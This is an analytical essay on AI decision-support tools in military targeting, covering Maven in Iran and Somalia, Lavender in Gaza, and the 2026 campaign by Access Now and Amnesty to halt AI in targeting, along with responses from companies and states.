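Mahmoudi was fairly careful in describing Claude's role, saying that the military had used it "to at least support" a decision-support system. Their best-known example goes further, but it is an illustration, which they introduced with the words "Imagine right now". In it, an operator asks a chatbot where fighters or hidden nuclear sites are likely to be, and gets a list with no explanation of how the chatbot chose the places or which databases it used. No published account documents an American operator asking a chatbot for a list of places and bombing them.

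The worry behind the example is reasonable. Mahmoudi called the chatbot a "sheath" over other software, each part of which makes its own estimates. Suppose one component identifies a building correctly 90 per cent of the time, a second links it to the right organisation 90 per cent of the time, and a third is right 90 per cent of the time about whether the organisation still uses it. If the errors are independent, all three are correct only about 73 per cent of the time. An operator who reads a fluent summary may not know that it rests on three estimates. A well-designed interface could show all three. CSIS says that Maven's users can check the labels its AI systems produce, but they may not have had time to do so in Iran.

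Mahmoudi also said that LLMs become less accurate as they get larger. That is wrong as a general claim, since the larger models of recent years have mostly been far more accurate than earlier ones. The deadliest known mistake of the war seems to have started with an old record, and a more accurate model could still be working from one.

On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 156 to 175. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door but had been fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and Central Command did not catch the error. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not published its findings by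 late November.

The Minab school strike fits Mahmoudi's argument that AI speeds up killing much better than his argument that AI excuses it. Nothing in this reporting suggests that American commanders wanted to destroy a school and needed software to excuse it. People had made the error about ten years earlier, but a force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day has little time to find an old error in its files. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

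### The cost of going to war

"Wars are supposed to be costly," Mahmoudi said in April, because the cost discourages people from starting them. That cost includes money, staff and the long arguments over intelligence before a strike. Mahmoudi argued that as strikes require less of all three, leaders use force in disputes they would once have left to diplomats. Mahmoudi cited the American drone campaigns in Afghanistan and elsewhere as a precedent. Operators far from any danger struck people based on their movements, and once killed a bride and groom.

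A general objection to making war easier to wage would also apply to better battlefield medicine, which nobody wants to give up for that reason. Mahmoudi's argument is stronger when applied to reducing the time and effort spent on deliberation, because someone deliberating might discover that a strike, or a war, is a bad idea.

The Iran war supports only part of this. Striking targets was easy for the United States, which hit 13,000 in the first month, O'Connor reports. By July the commander of US forces in the region was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. But the war itself has been difficult. Almost nine months after it began, Iran was still attacking American forces and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".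 That suggests a slightly different argument from Mahmoudi's, in which AI makes war look easy to the people deciding whether to start one. There is no public evidence that Maven's speed influenced President Trump's decision to attack.

### Whether the software caused the deaths

Mahmoudi's two arguments differ on whether AI caused more deaths. If an army had already decided on its strikes and AI merely excused them, then without AI the same people would have died under some other excuse. His argument about speed is that AI raised the number of dead. Both can be true only if the excuse itself made more killing possible, for instance because officers who would have refused to bomb a family on a hunch were willing to do it based on a score from an AI system. Some testimony from Gaza suggests this happened, but no one has shown how many officers would otherwise have refused.

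Much evidence supports the main rival explanation, that permissive rules drove the deaths. People decided to bomb junior militants at home and decided how many civilian deaths to accept. The army also had estimates of civilian deaths in its target files and struck anyway, so a lack of information was often not the problem.

But the new rules couldn't lead to strikes without targets. In the first days of the war the army reportedly had fewer approved targets than the prime minister wanted, and Lavender reportedly supplied tens of thousands of names. A list of junior militants would have been of little use for bombing homes under the pre-war rules, and the new rules would have applied to far fewer people without such a list. Since either would have had much less effect alone, it makes little sense to ask what share of the deaths each caused.

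US strikes in Somalia offer a rough comparison. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and the Intercept, Shabibi (2026) looked at what happened after an early version of Maven arrived there in December 2017. Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

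Most of that increase came from the number of strikes, which rose by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. One would expect this pattern if AI mainly helped the military strike more often, but also if the rules had been loosened. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where a lower standard applied. According to the investigation, nobody can isolate the effect of AI while the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used it.

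One case from Syria shows the causal link more clearly. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim. The commander would probably not have attacked the vehicle if the software had not found it. But the software did not establish that the men were fighters, and the commander still made the decision to attack.

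Defenders of these tools say they can help armies take precautions. A program could show a planner how many civilians different bombs and different times of day would put at risk, and RUSI thought this could reduce deaths or lead commanders to cancel strikes. CSIS says Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software gathers the data, analysts could in principle spend far longer on each target.

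They could also spend the saved time on more targets, and the record so far mostly shows them doing that. The exercise results that CSIS cites measure performance and staffing, not civilian harm. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. Defenders of the technology are right about what it could do, but they need an example of an army that used the saved time to check its targets more carefully.

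RUSI raised a different objection, concluding that failures of accuracy in targeting "must be blamed solely on human choices". Erskine and Miller likewise warn that treating AI as an agent that can bear responsibility lets leaders "off the moral hook". Mahmoudi largely agrees, since calling AI an alibi implies that people are using it to avoid blame. But some of Mahmoudi's other language, such as "automated process of target selection and killing", obscures those people's role. In Gaza they include the officers who chose Lavender's threshold, the commanders who set the limits on civilian deaths, and whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough.

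## The call to halt AI in targeting, June to December 2026

On June 15, 2026, Access Now and Amnesty International published a joint statement calling on companies to stop supplying AI for targeting and on states to stop using it. Mahmoudi helped shape the statement and signed it. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now, who also worked on it, told Computer Says Maybe that the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic earlier that year, when some people had celebrated Anthropic as "the good guys", had prompted the statement.

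Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* lists 137 organisations and 165 individuals as signatories. More than 50 of the individuals gave Google or Google DeepMind as their employer, seven gave OpenAI, and none gave Anthropic.

### The demands

The signatories ask three things of technology companies:

- Companies should not enter into or fulfil contracts with military agencies or armed groups "that commit possible violations of international law".
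- They should not sell, transfer, service or export AI decision-support systems for kill chains and human targeting, including target generation and remote biometric surveillance.
- They should not sell or export decision-support systems for non-lethal purposes, including LLMs, for use in military decision-making until genuine accountability, meaningful human control, oversight and transparency are possible.

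States should halt the use of AI tools in military targeting and disclose how they currently use AI in hostilities. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), as published on its American website, lists the second and third demands on companies under the heading for states, apparently by mistake.

Only the demand about non-lethal systems includes a condition for lifting it. The signatories argue that no technical or procedural fix for targeting systems works "currently", which suggests that one might work later, but they set no test that a targeting system could pass to end the halt.

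Fatafta went further on the podcast, saying that companies should not enter into military contracts "full stop". The written demand covers only militaries that may be breaking international law. The practical difference is fairly small, because few armies that have fought recently could rule out "possible violations". But the written demand would still let a country that has been at peace for decades buy some software, which Fatafta's version would prohibit.

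The distinction between lethal and non-lethal systems is harder to maintain. Fatafta pointed out that companies sell LLMs for translation and transcription as ordinary office tools, and that Israel used such tools on intercepted Palestinian calls. A translation program can become part of a kill chain without any change to the software, and often only the army knows this has happened. Fatafta therefore wants companies to label technology they sell for military use, and governments to control its export, but has little faith that governments would apply the controls properly.

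### Leverage

Mahmoudi bases the duties of companies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding set of standards from 2011. Under these principles, a company that causes or contributes to abuse must stop, and one that is only linked to the abuse through a customer must use its leverage to end it. Mahmoudi said in June that companies "have power, they know they have power". A few minutes later, Fatafta said that companies "don't have any leverage when they enter into military contracts". The joint statement includes both views.

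Recent events in the United States mostly support Fatafta. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected those terms and made a deal with OpenAI, according to WRTV's *OpenAI CEO says company adding safeguards after criticism over Pentagon AI deal*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then told employees that the company doesn't "get to make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of its technology, Good Morning America reported in *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says* (2026). But a supplier can sometimes act in the middle of a contract, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it disabled services for an Israeli defence ministry unit.

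Mahmoudi and Fatafta disagree less than it seems, because the leverage Mahmoudi means is largely the power to walk away from a contract. They said companies should not fulfil a contract if they can't reduce the risks they find, or if the customer withholds the information they need to assess those risks. The second condition would rule out much classified work. OpenAI, for instance, accepts in its principles for national security partnerships that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings.

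But walking away does little if a competitor takes the contract, as OpenAI did. A refusal by every major supplier would be a serious obstacle for the Pentagon, which is a good reason to address the whole industry at once. Such a refusal would also make the contract more valuable to any company that accepted it anyway.

### Future courts and present costs

Mahmoudi expects accountability to take years. "It might not be now", they said, and suggested ten years. They want tech workers to warn executives when a product is helping to commit crimes, so that a future court has a record that the executives knew and did nothing. Some material for that record already exists. On April 27, 2026, more than 560 Google employees wrote to their chief executive asking the company to refuse classified military work. Mahmoudi also mentioned René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, who resigned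 from Google over its Pentagon deals.

Letters like these could matter in court, because complicity depends on what a person knew. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted people of aiding a crime if they knew their help would assist it. The International Criminal Court has a stricter rule for aiding and abetting. The person must have helped for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and an executive who ignored a warning to keep a contract could still deny having that purpose. The court also tries only individuals, so any case against a company would have to be brought elsewhere.

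A warning letter also doesn't show what the product did. Prosecutors would need the army's records to connect a cloud service or an LLM to a particular strike. Mahmoudi's plan therefore depends heavily on the demand that states disclose how they use AI, which got much less attention in the interview than the paper trail.

Mahmoudi wants human rights groups to make abusive products "costly". Near the end of the June interview, Mahmoudi proposed that these groups stop using the companies' products, even if they lose some funding. Mahmoudi suggested free and open-source software instead, noting that its developers had already built systems that human rights groups use to preserve evidence. Mahmoudi also said several groups were reconsidering their dependence on Microsoft after the Azure reports.

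The lost subscriptions would hardly matter to Microsoft or Google. Mahmoudi's argument is about reputation, since a human rights group that uses a company's products lends it some respectability. Companies seem to want that respectability. The podcast's host, Alix Dunn, described an Anthropic programme to pay about 1,000 people to work inside nonprofit organisations, which Fatafta called a marketing scheme. But a bad reputation may not be enough to end a military contract. After the backlash over its Pentagon deal, OpenAI added safeguards and kept the deal. Resignations by researchers who are hard to replace would probably hurt a company more than a boycott by charities.

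### Whether any fix works

The signatories argue that neither a "human in the loop" nor guardrails in a model can prevent the harm. Mahmoudi said that the speed, scale, opacity and biases of these systems, and their questionable data, make lawful use "completely unrealistic".

Taken literally, this claim is too strong. In Gaza the Israeli army could have kept its pre-war checks on targets in their homes, continued its damage assessments after strikes on junior militants, and assigned enough officers to spend half an hour on each name. These measures required no new technology and would probably have saved lives. The testimony from Gaza supports the weaker claim that an army may drop its safeguards when it wants more targets, which is a good reason not to rely on its promises.

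Similar evidence comes from the United States. In *Testing the Limits*, published in August 2026, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, report that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. They also describe a possible technical fix. The Pentagon says the centre developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant that cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an army exercise.

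Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified these claims and that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. They are right on both points, but without an independent test, the Pentagon can't show that such a tool works and the signatories can't know that it fails.

The statement also quotes Anthropic's admission that frontier AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. This is weak support for halting decision-support systems, because with those systems a person is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. In April, Mahmoudi asked Computer Says Maybe why a military that only wanted to search its own database needed a large language model instead of a small one. The question is sensible, and it implies that some designs are safer than others.

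### Larger models and synthetic data

In April Mahmoudi also gave two technical reasons to distrust LLMs. They said that research by Abeba Birhane, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, showed that larger models are both less accurate and more biased. Larger models are generally not less accurate, and the evidence on bias is mixed. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), by Birhane and colleagues, compared models that match images to text, trained on either 400 million or 2 billion samples. The bigger dataset raised the probability of labelling a photograph of a Black man "criminal" by 65 per cent in the larger models but lowered it by 20 per cent in the smaller ones. This is a serious warning about software that interprets faces or drone video, but it does not show that LLMs in general become more biased with size.

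Confident errors are a better reason for concern, and training can reduce them. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on difficult factual questions. The older model almost never declined to answer and got 75 per cent of the questions wrong, while the newer one declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong. That is an improvement, but a 26 per cent error rate would be terrible in a target file.

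Mahmoudi also claimed that models trained on synthetic (AI-generated) data get worse over time. Shumailov and colleagues found this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), where they trained each model on the output of the one before. A limited sample of a model's output tends to leave out rare cases, so these become rarer with each new model and eventually disappear.

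This depends on throwing away the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed a simple linear model. When each generation's data replaced the previous generation's, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations. When they kept the real data and added the synthetic data, the error never rose above about 1.64 times its initial level. Developers now use synthetic data deliberately. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used the output of its R1 model to make smaller models much better at mathematics.

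A different feedback loop is more dangerous in targeting. If an army records everyone it kills as a fighter and then trains its software on those records, the software learns to repeat the army's mistakes. No published account shows that Israel retrained Lavender this way.

### Testing, a moratorium or a halt

Shoker signed the June statement, yet the article with Dorsey sets out conditions under which a military could be allowed to use these systems. They want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law. States would have to test it under realistic conditions, including the operators, the chain of command and the time pressure, and let independent overseers audit the results. Shoker and Dorsey say the AI companies' existing safety tests leave out military decision support and international law.

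Examiners could run a fairly simple test of human review by planting the files of known civilians in a list of proposed targets and counting how many of them the officers catch in 20 seconds and how many in half an hour. A high catch rate would be evidence against the claim that human review can't work, while an army would find it very hard to explain away a low one.

A state's system would stay switched off until the state produced such proof, so this proposal also begins with a halt. It would give militaries a reason to collect evidence and share it, but it would be hard to find an independent body with access to classified systems and the power to refuse approval.

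Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) takes a position between the two. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states meet several conditions. They must exclude unreliable data and data gathered in violation of human rights, keep the pace of work within what users can mentally handle, and ensure that their systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that these qualities will be hard to establish, because simulations give only a partial picture and data from one war may be a poor test for another.

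The wording matters for tools that protect civilians. A program that only warned a planner about a nearby school would not obviously be "the basis" for a targeting decision, so the moratorium might allow it. Under the joint statement, states would stop using any AI tool in targeting, which seems to include that program. This is a drawback of the broader halt, though the signatories could reply that militaries have not shown that such tools save lives.

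Human Rights Watch also argues that an army that chooses a faster method should not be able to use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for skipping careful checks, even though the law requires only feasible precautions. Shoker and Dorsey add that technology can raise the legal standard, because a military has less excuse for skipping an extra check that its software makes practical.

Supporters say AI makes strikes more precise. Shoker and Dorsey counter with Airwars' count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. That toll is terrible, but judging whether AI made the strikes more precise also requires an estimate of how many people the same strikes would have killed without it.

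Governments mainly cite competition with rivals. The Pentagon believes it needs the most capable models "without guardrails" to stay ahead of its competitors, according to *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security. An article in Foreign Policy (2026) makes the more cautious case that militaries should use AI but also deal with its limits, such as new kinds of failure and vulnerability to hacking.

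The joint statement does not address what a state should do if its enemy ignores the halt, which is a serious gap. A country that gives up AI targeting could lose soldiers and civilians to an opponent with faster targeting. That risk is an argument for having capable systems, but it does not justify using them without checks. The argument also does not fit Gaza very well, because nothing suggests that Hamas had a comparable targeting system that Israel needed to outpace.

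### Responses by December 2026

Amnesty wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on May 5, before the statement came out. In a reply dated May 12, OpenAI (2026) argued that military use of AI was increasingly unavoidable and that the task was to limit the harm. It listed three "red lines" in its work with the Pentagon: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty published OpenAI's reply, according to the accompanying notice, *Global* (Amnesty International, 2026).

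The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than the second red line. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy and can change it. The red line on automated decisions may not help much either, because an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has formally made the decision.

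OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), posted on July 8, partly meets that objection. It says that human judgment must be "meaningful in practice" and recognises that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess its output. But it also defends the use of AI by democracies to protect people, and says that targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed" and will receive heightened scrutiny. OpenAI therefore accepts part of Mahmoudi's diagnosis but rejects the call for a halt.

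Amnesty International's own objection to LLMs goes beyond their use in war. In May, its *Unlawful by design* (2026) called for a ban on standalone generative AI systems built on unlawful web scraping. Amnesty would still object to an LLM built that way even if a military met every condition in the joint statement.

The UN General Assembly had arranged informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June, though not treaty negotiations. Fatafta's complaint that month that no state seemed willing to discuss the subject was therefore too pessimistic. Just Security's catalogue of articles on AI lists a July piece on new proposals in Congress to protect civilians from military AI. The catalogue runs to early November and includes nothing by Mahmoudi, who does not appear to have made any later public statement about the demands.

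In November, states meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. But Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

Even a binding treaty might not affect the systems Mahmoudi criticises. Human Rights Watch treats decision-support systems as a separate subject from autonomous weapons. If the drafters do the same, their rules will not cover Lavender as long as an officer approves each name. The drafters could cover such systems by requiring that the officer have enough time and information to make a real decision, but they would first have to agree that their mandate allows this.
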